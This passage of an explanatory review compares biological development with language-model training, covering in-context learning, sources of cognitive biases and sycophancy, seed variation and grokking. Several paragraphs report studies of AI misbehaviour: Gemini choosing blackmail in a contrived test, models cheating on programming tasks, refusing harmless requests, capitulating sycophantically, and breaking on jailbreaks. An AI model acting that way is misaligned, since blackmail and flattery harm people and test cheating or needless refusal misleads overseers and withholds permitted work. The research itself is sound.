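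Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change inside two-layer transformers. The strategy that took over still depended on the sequence, because the network used the label it had memorised for a character only if that label appeared there. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence, the network at first copied the new label for each character, but later in training it gave the old one.

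Both strategies use nearly the same second layer, which copies a label to the output. For in-context learning, the first layer links each label to the image before it, but later its heads mostly stop drawing on the previous position. The researchers confirmed that the second layer stays nearly the same by taking copies of the network from different points in training and giving each the final version of that layer. This hardly changed the behaviour of copies taken after the earliest stage of training.

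The strategies therefore compete for the first layer and cooperate in the second. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made very slow progress, but they learned quickly if the researchers supplied a second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. A simple model captures both effects:

L = (L₁ + μ)L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

L₁ is the error of in-context learning, which needs three lists of numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, to reach their targets. L₂ is the error of the rival strategy, which needs *d*, *b* and *c*. The shared *b* and *c* represent the second layer. The last term increases the loss if both *a* and *d* are kept, because the first layer can't do both jobs. Here α sets the strength of this competition and is unrelated to skew. Reducing either error lowers the loss, but if μ is above zero, only the rival strategy can bring it to zero. The researchers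 made *d* eight times as long as *a*, so it takes longer to learn. In simulations, *a* nearly reaches its target, then shrinks to zero as *d* takes over.

In the model, the faster strategy persists permanently if μ is zero. The researchers therefore tried to make in-context learning as accurate as the competing strategy by using exactly the same image in the context and the query, instead of two drawings of the same character. In-context learning then persisted, both in the small networks and in 12-layer ones. Leading to a successful change in the data is better evidence for the model than fitting results already known.

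### A comparison with genetic assimilation

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) compare in-context learning to biological plasticity, because the same weights produce different behaviour given different prompts. They compare the fading of in-context learning to genetic assimilation, as when Waddington's flies came to lose a crossvein without the heat shock.

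The comparison led the researchers to vary how often the labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were correct. In line with evolutionary theory, stable labels favoured memorisation, and changing labels with reliable prompts favoured in-context learning. But if the prompt labels were always correct, the networks kept using them even when the labels never changed. Biologists would expect plasticity to disappear in a stable environment, because maintaining it uses resources.

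Networks first learned whichever strategy was easier. They began by copying from the prompt when there were 1,623 characters to memorise, but by memorising when there were only 100. They also began with in-weights learning when predicting points on a sine curve, because fitting one average curve is easier than working out a new curve from each prompt.

Ku and colleagues don't claim that the underlying mechanisms are the same. One reason for caution is that the two-layer networks in the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues still needed the right label to appear in the sequence, whereas Waddington's assimilated flies no longer needed heat.

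### People and transformers

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave a similar task to 530 people. Each participant saw an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven digits, and had to choose a digit. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Participants were not told this rule, but could either discover it or memorise a digit for each image.

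| Training images | People's accuracy on new images, using the rule | People's accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| All different (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Highly repetitive (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Chance was 10%. Transformers showed the same pattern, and both groups switched from one strategy to the other at around α = 1. LSTMs and plain feed-forward networks learned the training task but did not learn in context.

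The study also casts doubt on the idea that α = 1 lets one network learn both strategies well. At that value, some transformers learned the rule and others memorised, so the average could be good even if no single network did both. Chan and colleagues used larger networks and many more classes, which may explain the disagreement, although Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same division in networks of up to ten layers. Drawing half the images from an even distribution and half from a skewed one worked better, with 62% of transformers and 34% of people doing well on both tests.

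The order of the examples affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied images first applied the rule better than those who saw the repetitive ones first, and their memory was no worse. When Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield divided transformers' training into a varied half and a repetitive half, the networks learned the strategy that suited the first half and lost it during the second, whichever half came first. Networks can, however, show human-like effects of order within a prompt. *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that grouping similar examples together helps language models with rule-like tasks, as it helps people.

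## Exchanging fine-tuning data between models: where cognitive biases come from

Two language models from different developers usually differ in both their pretraining and their fine-tuning data, so a difference in their behaviour could come from either. Biologists have the same problem with animals, because parents usually supply both the genes and the upbringing. They can separate the two by *cross-fostering*, which means giving newborn animals to parents of another strain or species. Cross-fostered deer mice, for example, still dug their biological parents' kind of burrow.

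Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did something similar with language models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pretrained models, each with its usual fine-tuning dataset, and swapped the datasets to find out whether the models' cognitive biases come from pretraining, the fine-tuning data or chance.

### What cross-fostering can separate

Male mice sing at ultrasonic pitches when they meet a female. Songs of the inbred strain B6 are strongest at 70–80 kHz, and those of the inbred strain BALB at 50–60 kHz. In *Cross Fostering Experiments Suggest That Mice Songs Are Innate* (2011), Kikusui, Nakanishi and colleagues gave newborn males of each strain to parents of the other. As adults, these males sang like their genetic parents. For the mix of syllables, the test statistic F, which is around 1 when a factor has no effect, was 25.9 for strain and 0.91 for fostering.

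The pups had spent gestation inside a mother of their own strain, so the difference may not be purely genetic. *Effects of Cross-Fostering on Development and Behavior* (Smith, Millard and Cramer) points out that ordinary rearing mixes the effects of genotype with those of the environment before and after birth. Cross-fostering tests only the effects of the environment after birth.

Embryo transfer can separate the effects of genes from those of the womb. According to Emory University, Darlene Francis and Thomas Insel moved embryos from B6 females, a low-stress strain, into BALB females, a high-stress strain. They then gave the newborns to mothers of either strain. Olson (2003), in *Nurture trumps nature in mice behavior study*, reports that genetically identical mice whose environments had differed both before and after birth showed dramatic differences in stress responses and learning as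 adults. The song experiment used the same two strains, so what holds for one trait may not hold for another.

Fostering itself can also affect behaviour. *Foster Dams Rear Fighters* reports that B6 males grow up more aggressive with any foster mother, even a B6 one, than with their biological mother. A cross-fostered mouse is therefore best compared with a mouse raised by a foster mother of its own strain.

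Exchanging fine-tuning datasets between models can show whether a behaviour follows the pretrained weights, which correspond to the genotype, or the fine-tuning data, which corresponds to the upbringing. But the weights depend on the model's architecture, size and pretraining text, and the exchange can't separate these influences. That would require pretraining the same architecture on different texts, which is roughly the counterpart of embryo transfer. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

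### Repeating the fine-tuning

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from logical reasoning. For example, people may prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 such biases, 30 from an existing benchmark with 1,000 test cases for each bias and two from their own earlier work.

Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that should trigger the bias. To test anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what percentage of some resource to allocate. The other prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. For most of the biases, the score is

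m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer to the neutral prompt, a₂ is the answer to the other, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means the bias that people show. A model that answers 50% to the neutral prompt and 70% to the other scores 20/70, or about 0.29.

One of the pretrained models was OLMo-7B, whose developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The other was T5-11B, which is usually fine-tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples to match the size of Tulu-2. To save computing power, they used *LoRA*, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

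They began by fine-tuning each model on its own dataset with three random seeds. Scores for some biases varied widely between seeds. OLMo's scores for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averaging over the seeds gave more stable scores, but these correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

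These repeats also serve the same purpose as fostering within a strain. OLMo's average score for the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, was −0.55 after the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own dataset, compared with −0.01 for the developers' version. The dataset was the same, so the difference must come from the procedure or from chance. If the researchers had compared the exchanged models only with the developers' originals, they could have attributed such a change to the new data.

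### Exchanging the datasets

Two models, two datasets and three seeds gave twelve fine-tuned models. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked which grouping of the points was tighter, by pretrained model or by dataset. One of their measures was the *silhouette score*. For each point it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its group and b is the average distance to the points in the other group. The average over all points is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if the grouping is meaningless.

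| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

On the 32 biases, only grouping by pretrained model did significantly better than shuffled labels. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the models' scenario scores, also divided them by pretrained model almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

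The ranking is fairly convincing, but the effect is modest. A silhouette score of 0.104 is much closer to 0 than to 1. On average, models with different pretraining were only 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining, and models fine-tuned on different datasets were only 4% farther apart than models fine-tuned on the same one. Much of the distance between models must come from something else, such as the random seed.

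The overall pattern also conceals large differences between biases, as these averages over three seeds show:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

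The framing effect and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) depend mostly on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depends mostly on the dataset. Information bias, seeking information that can't affect the decision, is strong only when T5 is fine-tuned on Flan, so it comes from an interaction between model and dataset, like the one between transformers and bursty data. On the published averages, changing the pretrained model moved the score more than changing the dataset did for 18 of the 32 biases and less for 13, with one tie. Many of the differences are small, and three seeds are too few to settle individual cases, but clearly not every bias comes from pretraining.

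Before fine-tuning, the biases hardly showed. On the three tests reported for the pretrained models, no bias score was above 0.09, while the developers' fine-tuned versions ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. If so, the two pretrained models carried something like cryptic variation, and fine-tuning exposed it as heat did in Waddington's flies. But the pretrained models may have shown little bias simply because their answers were close to random. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, they scored 28.6% and 23.0%, about what guessing would give.

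OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of architecture. And because LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, it might have limited how far the data could change each model. The researchers partly addressed both concerns with six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral, two 7-billion-weight models of more similar design. Grouping by pretrained model again gave a higher silhouette score, 0.096 against 0.014 for grouping by dataset. This is encouraging but weak support. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by pretrained model would score highest one time in ten even if the labels meant nothing.

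### Dispositions that come from later stages

A model's stated opinions seem to depend heavily on fine-tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written mostly by a language model. At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

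Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

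This is strong evidence that fine-tuning data can set a model's stated opinions, because the pretrained model stayed the same while the dataset changed. It doesn't show that pretraining matters less, since Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out. In the next stage, preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Bhatia and colleagues report that this stage rarely changes these opinions. But on one standard dataset, the probability of supporting action on climate change rose by 0.01, 0.20 or 0.27, depending on the algorithm, and the last two are not small compared with 0.38.

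Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short research update from June 2026, makes a similar claim about safety. The team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but none of the later training stages, such as reinforcement learning. These models scored much like the released versions on tests for behaviours that included refusing harmless requests, answering harmful ones and cheating on programming tasks.

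So the later stages seem to add little to these behaviours in Gemini. The title claims more than the comparison can support, because the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning. That would require the pretrained models' scores without any fine-tuning, which a reader of the post asked about. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed indirectly, if a model trained with it wrote some of the fine-tuning examples. The team warns against extending the result to other model families.

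The most detailed evidence concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion or objection but no new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked it across 741 checkpoints (saved copies) of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. In one test, the narrator admits to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Capitulation is the probability that the model changes its verdict after disagreement, minus the probability that it does so after a neutral remark.

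The overall level of capitulation emerged at different points in training in different models. In OLMo-3 7B it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the data began to include instructions. K2-Horizon capitulated from its first available checkpoint, while Apertus capitulated little until supervised fine-tuning raised its level from 0.10 to 0.27. Most models already capitulated before fine-tuning, and the later stages changed the level by a median of only 0.11, up or down.

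*Which* questions a model gives way on has a different history. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict the pattern in the released model, and measured

I = 1 − E₁/E₀

where E₀ is the prediction error using only the checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, and E₁ is the error after adding its pattern of capitulation. The pretrained model usually contributed almost nothing, with a median I of 0.03. For Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the error. A different model, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained base, removed only 19%. On the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised one Llama descendant's probability of changing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, and another's from 0.49 to 0.60.

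The number of models makes the general pattern credible, but Huang and Cai mostly observed other people's completed training runs. Data, training method and length of training changed together, so the study shows where the changes occur but not what causes them. The study also didn't repeat runs with different seeds, so some of the difference between models from the same base could be chance. Five versions of OLMo-3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning were exceptions to the pattern. The pretrained model predicted their final pattern much better, with I between 0.33 and 0.94.

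### Why traits differ in origin

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Itzhak and colleagues measured how irrelevant details shift a model's decisions, Bhatia and colleagues measured which side a model takes, and Google DeepMind mostly measured how a model handles risky requests. The studies also varied different factors, and as with bursty data, how much a factor seems to matter depends on what else varies.

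The differences may arise because the fine-tuning data teach some behaviours more directly than others. WildChat contains many answers on political topics, and a model can imitate their neutrality. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were written like refusals, so the same examples can teach both neutrality and a habit of refusing. Few examples show how to answer the same question when it is worded in two ways, so a model's susceptibility to framing may depend more on what it learned in pretraining. Loss aversion followed the dataset even though neither dataset was built to teach it, so this explanation may not hold for every bias.

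A second Google DeepMind experiment shows that traits can differ in origin even within one model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: it sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, chooses blackmail in a contrived test, and expresses distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's dataset each time but changed which model had written the answers, whereas Itzhak and colleagues had exchanged prompts and answers together.

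Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from OLMo's own dataset. Those two traits therefore depend mainly on the answers. Distress fell with the new prompts regardless of who wrote the answers, and it was still higher in Gemini than in OLMo after both trained on OLMo's data. Distress seems to depend partly on the prompts and partly on the pretrained model.

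The experiment also shows that removing data and replacing it can have very different effects. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's largely removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Gemini's remaining answers were apparently enough to produce the doubts unless other answers counteracted them. A developer who deleted these prompts and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the trait came from pretraining.

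### Whether an early origin makes a trait hard to change

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to address biases during pretraining than afterwards. That would follow if biases from pretraining were hard to remove later, but the exchange didn't test this. Tulu-2 and Flan weren't designed to remove cognitive biases, so a bias could survive both and still disappear after a short run of training on examples that correct it.

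Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested separately where biases come from and whether they persist. They studied reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning and are usually made by training a language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama preferred "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma words about relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to such words, which is good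 evidence that it began in pretraining.

To see how long the gap lasted, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. The gap narrowed as the data increased, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained in reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, using a method that preserves more of the original language model. So even for one kind of bias with an early origin, how long it persisted depended on the amount of data, the pretrained model and the training method. The preference pairs weren't chosen to correct this bias, and targeted examples might remove it much faster.

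A late origin doesn't guarantee that a trait is easy to change. Bhatia and colleagues used another model to help write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained their fine-tuned models to prefer one side. When the training favoured the opposing answers, an algorithm called DPO raised the smaller Llama model's probability of opposing abortion by 0.90. PPO, an algorithm that penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, raised it by 0.01 with the same preferences. Both runs started from the same mostly neutral stance, which the model had acquired from WildChat.

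To test directly whether an early origin makes a bias harder to change, researchers would compare biases that followed the pretrained model, such as the framing effect, with biases that followed the dataset, such as loss aversion. They would match the biases for starting strength and train against each with the same number of corrective examples. If early origin matters, more of the framing effect should remain. If both fade at the same rate, knowing where a bias came from does little to help predict how much of it will remain.

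## Random seeds and timed disturbances: when a training run becomes committed

When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, some of the model's cognitive biases varied widely. Biologists find similar differences between animals that have the same genes and grow up in the same surroundings. They attribute these differences to *developmental noise* (chance events during development), the ε in P = D(G, E, ε).

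Comparing runs with different random seeds shows which of a model's properties can vary by chance, but not when in training chance affects them. To find out when, researchers disturb a run at a chosen point and check whether it still reaches the same result. If a run becomes hard to redirect long before it ends, something like canalization has happened during training.

### Genetic copies that behave differently

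The Amazon molly is a small fish whose daughters are genetic copies of their mother and need no care after birth. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, put 26 newborn clones in identical tanks and photographed each one every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day, consistent differences between fish already accounted for about 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Fish that were fast in the first week still tended to be fast in the tenth, and the differences between individuals had widened.

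Some of this variation may not be noise. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 such fish from 13 mothers. A fish's mother explained 66% of the variation in swimming speed, while differences between individual fish explained only 6%. The mothers were also genetic copies and raised alike, so they probably influenced their young through something like hormones or the contents of the egg. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but they had only eight mothers. The mother explained 2% of the variation in time spent near the shelter and the individual explained 27%, so this behaviour is a better candidate for developmental noise.

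Gallagher and colleagues also exposed half the fish to chemical cues from a predator. These fish swam more slowly on average and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from one another about as much as the unexposed fish did. A disturbance can change a group's average behaviour without making its members more or less alike.

Noise in the wiring of the brain can have lasting effects on behaviour. *What makes each of us unique?* (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024) describes an experiment on genetically identical fruit flies. Certain visual neurons connect differently on the left and right sides of a fly's brain, and the size of the difference predicts how well the fly steers towards an object. Breeding from the most extreme flies did not shift their offspring's behaviour. Waddington's selection worked because his flies, unlike these, differed in their genes.

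Genes still matter a great deal. In *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026) found that variance between individuals was about three times as large in outbred crickets as in highly inbred ones.

### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gave an early demonstration in language models. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small added output layer.

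On new examples of the usual kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. A second test used sentence pairs that expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

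Like flies with cryptic variation, the copies looked alike in ordinary conditions but differed on an unusual test. Their hidden differences, however, came from chance during fine-tuning rather than from inheritance. These differences appeared mainly in one of the test's six categories of sentence pairs, and the copies scored fairly consistently on the other five.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training examples about equally well. A copy of the network that uses the shortcut and one that uses grammar can have almost the same loss, so small chance differences determine which one training produces.

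### What repeats from seed to seed

The copies of BERT shared their pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied chance in pretraining itself by training small language models from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed set both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text.

Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through similar phases of learning at similar times. The exceptions were two of the largest models, whose loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy did. However, these statistics reliably predicted a run's final accuracy only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to be very useful.

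Models with similar accuracy still disagreed about individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is how often two models choose the same answer, and c is how often they would do so by chance. For most of training, κ was around 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means two models agree on about 62.5% of questions.

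Gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues think the bias tests were unreliable and that the models' actual biases may have differed less. Before attributing any difference in disposition to the seed, researchers need to know how much the score changes when they test the same model twice.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with five random seeds at each size. At first, all the models spread their probability almost evenly across tokens. By about step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions were very similar. As they began to use the context, their predictions diverged sharply until about step 2,000, roughly 1.4% of the way through training. After that, the larger models slowly became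 more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The differences between the fish, by contrast, kept growing.

The models got better at predicting text even while they were diverging, so they were improving in different ways. Their predictions eventually agreed well on common words and function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on rare words, nouns and verbs.

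Similar behaviour could still come from different internal mechanisms. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, examined this in four seeds of a tiny transformer with two layers of eight attention heads. They slightly changed the weights of one head at a time and estimated how the loss on a particular token varied along with the model's overall loss. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per head. They then mapped the tokens at several points in training, placing those with similar numbers close together.

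The four final maps looked much alike, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. For example, word endings lay along one side and tokens that complete a repeated sequence along the other. But the jobs of individual heads differed between models. Head 0 completed the induction circuit in one model and head 6 did in another, while the other two models each used a pair of heads. The eight heads in a layer have the same design and start with random weights, so nothing in the loss favours one of them for the job.

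Training could also take different routes to the same structure. All four maps ended with a "spacing fin", a cluster of space characters that follow other spaces, which suggests that the models learned to count spaces. In two of the runs, this cluster broke away from the rest of the map during training. The models had only 3 million weights, and Wang and colleagues studied just one seed closely, so they may have missed finer differences.

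Runs with different seeds seem to produce the most similar results where the training data tightly constrain what the model learns. Every run sees the word "the" an enormous number of times, and training corrects the model's mistakes on it each time. Chance can have more influence on how the model handles a rare word or a misleading sentence pair, and on which attention head performs a given function.

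Dispositions can be partly repeatable in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that how often a model refuses harmful requests depends strongly on its pretraining data, but which ones it refuses depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. Fine-tuning adds more random variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful, though the amount varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the same fine-tuning gave a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

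A property that appears with every seed is robust to noise, but a little corrective training might still change it in every run.

### Grokking and short changes to weight decay

Kittens that cannot see through one eye during a few early weeks are left with poor vision in that eye, while the same deprivation does little harm to an adult cat. In 2017, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported a similar *critical period* in networks that classify images. They first trained the networks on blurred pictures to imitate the effect of cataracts. If the blurred stage lasted too long, later training on sharp pictures never fully made up for it.

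In 2019, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto found that the timing of *weight decay* matters as well. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, in addition to the usual update:

w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηλw

The number λ sets its strength. It affected the networks mainly when applied early and made little difference near the end of training.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly changed weight decay to find out when a run becomes committed. In *grokking*, a network first gets every training example right but does no better than chance on new ones. It can stay like this for thousands of steps before learning the general rule quite suddenly. This delay is useful for experiments because the network has finished fitting its training examples but has not yet shown which solution it will reach.

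Lin and Wang trained small networks on three arithmetic tasks:

| Task | Runs analysed | Runs screened to find them | Disturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two numbers both odd or both even? | 30 | 1,000 | 81,190 |
| Is the number of 1s odd at three particular positions in a string of 50 bits? | 24 | 508 | 89,750 |
| What remains when the sum of two numbers is divided by 67? | 16 | No screening | 68,320 |

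In each of these 70 runs, they saved the complete state of training every 25 steps. From each saved state they started ten copies and gave each a *pulse*, a 500-step change in weight decay. Five copies had stronger decay than usual and five had weaker. Training then continued with the normal weight decay. This made 239,260 disturbed copies in all. The pulses were mild, and the largest in the odd-or-even task changed weight decay by only 5%.

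The effect of a pulse was the change in the time the network took to generalize:

ΔT = T(pulse) − T(no pulse)

T is the first step at which the network reaches a chosen accuracy on new examples, such as 90%. A negative ΔT means the pulse made the network generalize earlier.

In one odd-or-even run, the network had fitted its training examples by step 375 and reached 95% accuracy on new ones at around step 9,600. Pulses of higher or lower weight decay had erratic effects before about step 5,000. A slightly stronger pulse might speed up generalization where a weaker one had delayed it. Starting between about steps 5,000 and 5,500, more weight decay consistently sped up generalization, less delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. The network was still guessing on new examples at that point, so the shift was not visible in its accuracy.

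The effects shifted from erratic to ordered in all three tasks. A gradual change in the overall size of the weights doesn't seem to explain this shift. In the odd-or-even runs, that size stayed within about 4% of its starting value during the long wait, and its small changes did not coincide with the effects becoming more ordered.

### Measuring whether two networks found the same solution

An ordered effect on timing doesn't show that the pulsed network reached the same solution as the original. To check this, Lin and Wang used a *loss barrier*. They took the original network and a pulsed copy, each at the moment it first reached 95% accuracy, and blended their weights in different proportions. If A and B are the two sets of weights, the barrier is

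B(A, B) = max over s of { L((1 − s)A + sB) − [(1 − s)L(A) + sL(B)] }

where s runs from 0 to 1 and L is the loss on new examples. Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and a half-and-half blend has a loss of 0.9. A straight line between the two losses would give 0.2 at the halfway point, so the blend is 0.7 too high. The barrier is the largest such excess along the path, which Lin and Wang checked at 51 points.

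A barrier near zero means the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or *basin*. A high barrier means the direct path between them passes through networks that perform badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues applied this idea to the 100 copies of BERT. The copies that used the word-matching shortcut lay in a separate basin from those that used grammar, so in this case a model's basin corresponded to how it behaved on unusual sentences.

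In the odd-or-even task, early pulses often left a high barrier between the copy and the original. With later pulses, the barrier fell towards zero at about the time the effects on timing became ordered. Lin and Wang call this the canalization of solution selection, borrowing Waddington's picture of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a valley that becomes deeper and narrower. A push near the top can send the ball into another valley, but a push further down only changes when it arrives.

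The late pulses no longer affected which solution the model learned, but they still changed when it generalized. This could matter in practice because developers don't train a model until every behaviour has appeared. If they stop at a fixed step, a late disturbance that only delays a behaviour could leave the finished model without it.

A late pulse also has less time to push two networks apart, which alone could explain why the barriers fell. Lin and Wang checked this in three runs by comparing pulses that began only 500 steps apart and following both sets of copies for several thousand steps. The copies with earlier pulses moved away from the original's path, while those with later pulses mostly stayed close to it. This makes lack of time a less likely explanation, although the comparison used a two-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional path.

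Other details fit the picture of the valley less neatly. In the remainder task, barriers were already low well before the effects on timing became ordered. With a different penalty on the weights, the barrier on new examples was near zero almost throughout, and only the barrier on the training examples fell late. The two signs of commitment can therefore appear at different times. Copies that never reached 95% accuracy have no barrier to measure, and some odd-or-even runs had many such copies, so the results may leave out the pulses that did the most damage.

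For the odd-or-even task, only 105 of the 1,000 runs showed a long wait followed by a sharp improvement, and Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of these. The remainder task is stronger evidence of a general pattern because they used all 16 of its runs and the results were very consistent.

### Small disturbances at the start of training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a more ordinary task, recognising objects in small photographs. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and added a little noise to the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same photographs in the same order, so any later difference came from that disturbance.

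At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copy to a separate basin. The same small disturbances had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. By the halfway point, only very large ones had any effect on the final barrier. Networks with fewer but wider layers were more stable, and so were those whose step size rose more slowly at the beginning, but even combining the two did not remove the instability at the start.

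Two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they compute the same thing, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes a network's weights but not what it computes. The researchers therefore rearranged the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as they could. This did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal responses to the same pictures also differed. The early disturbances had therefore probably led to different solutions.

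The direction of a disturbance mattered little at the start of training. Later, networks withstood random noise better than an equally large change in the direction of a training step. This supports the earlier suspicion that random noise is a poor guide to how well a behaviour will withstand fine-tuning.

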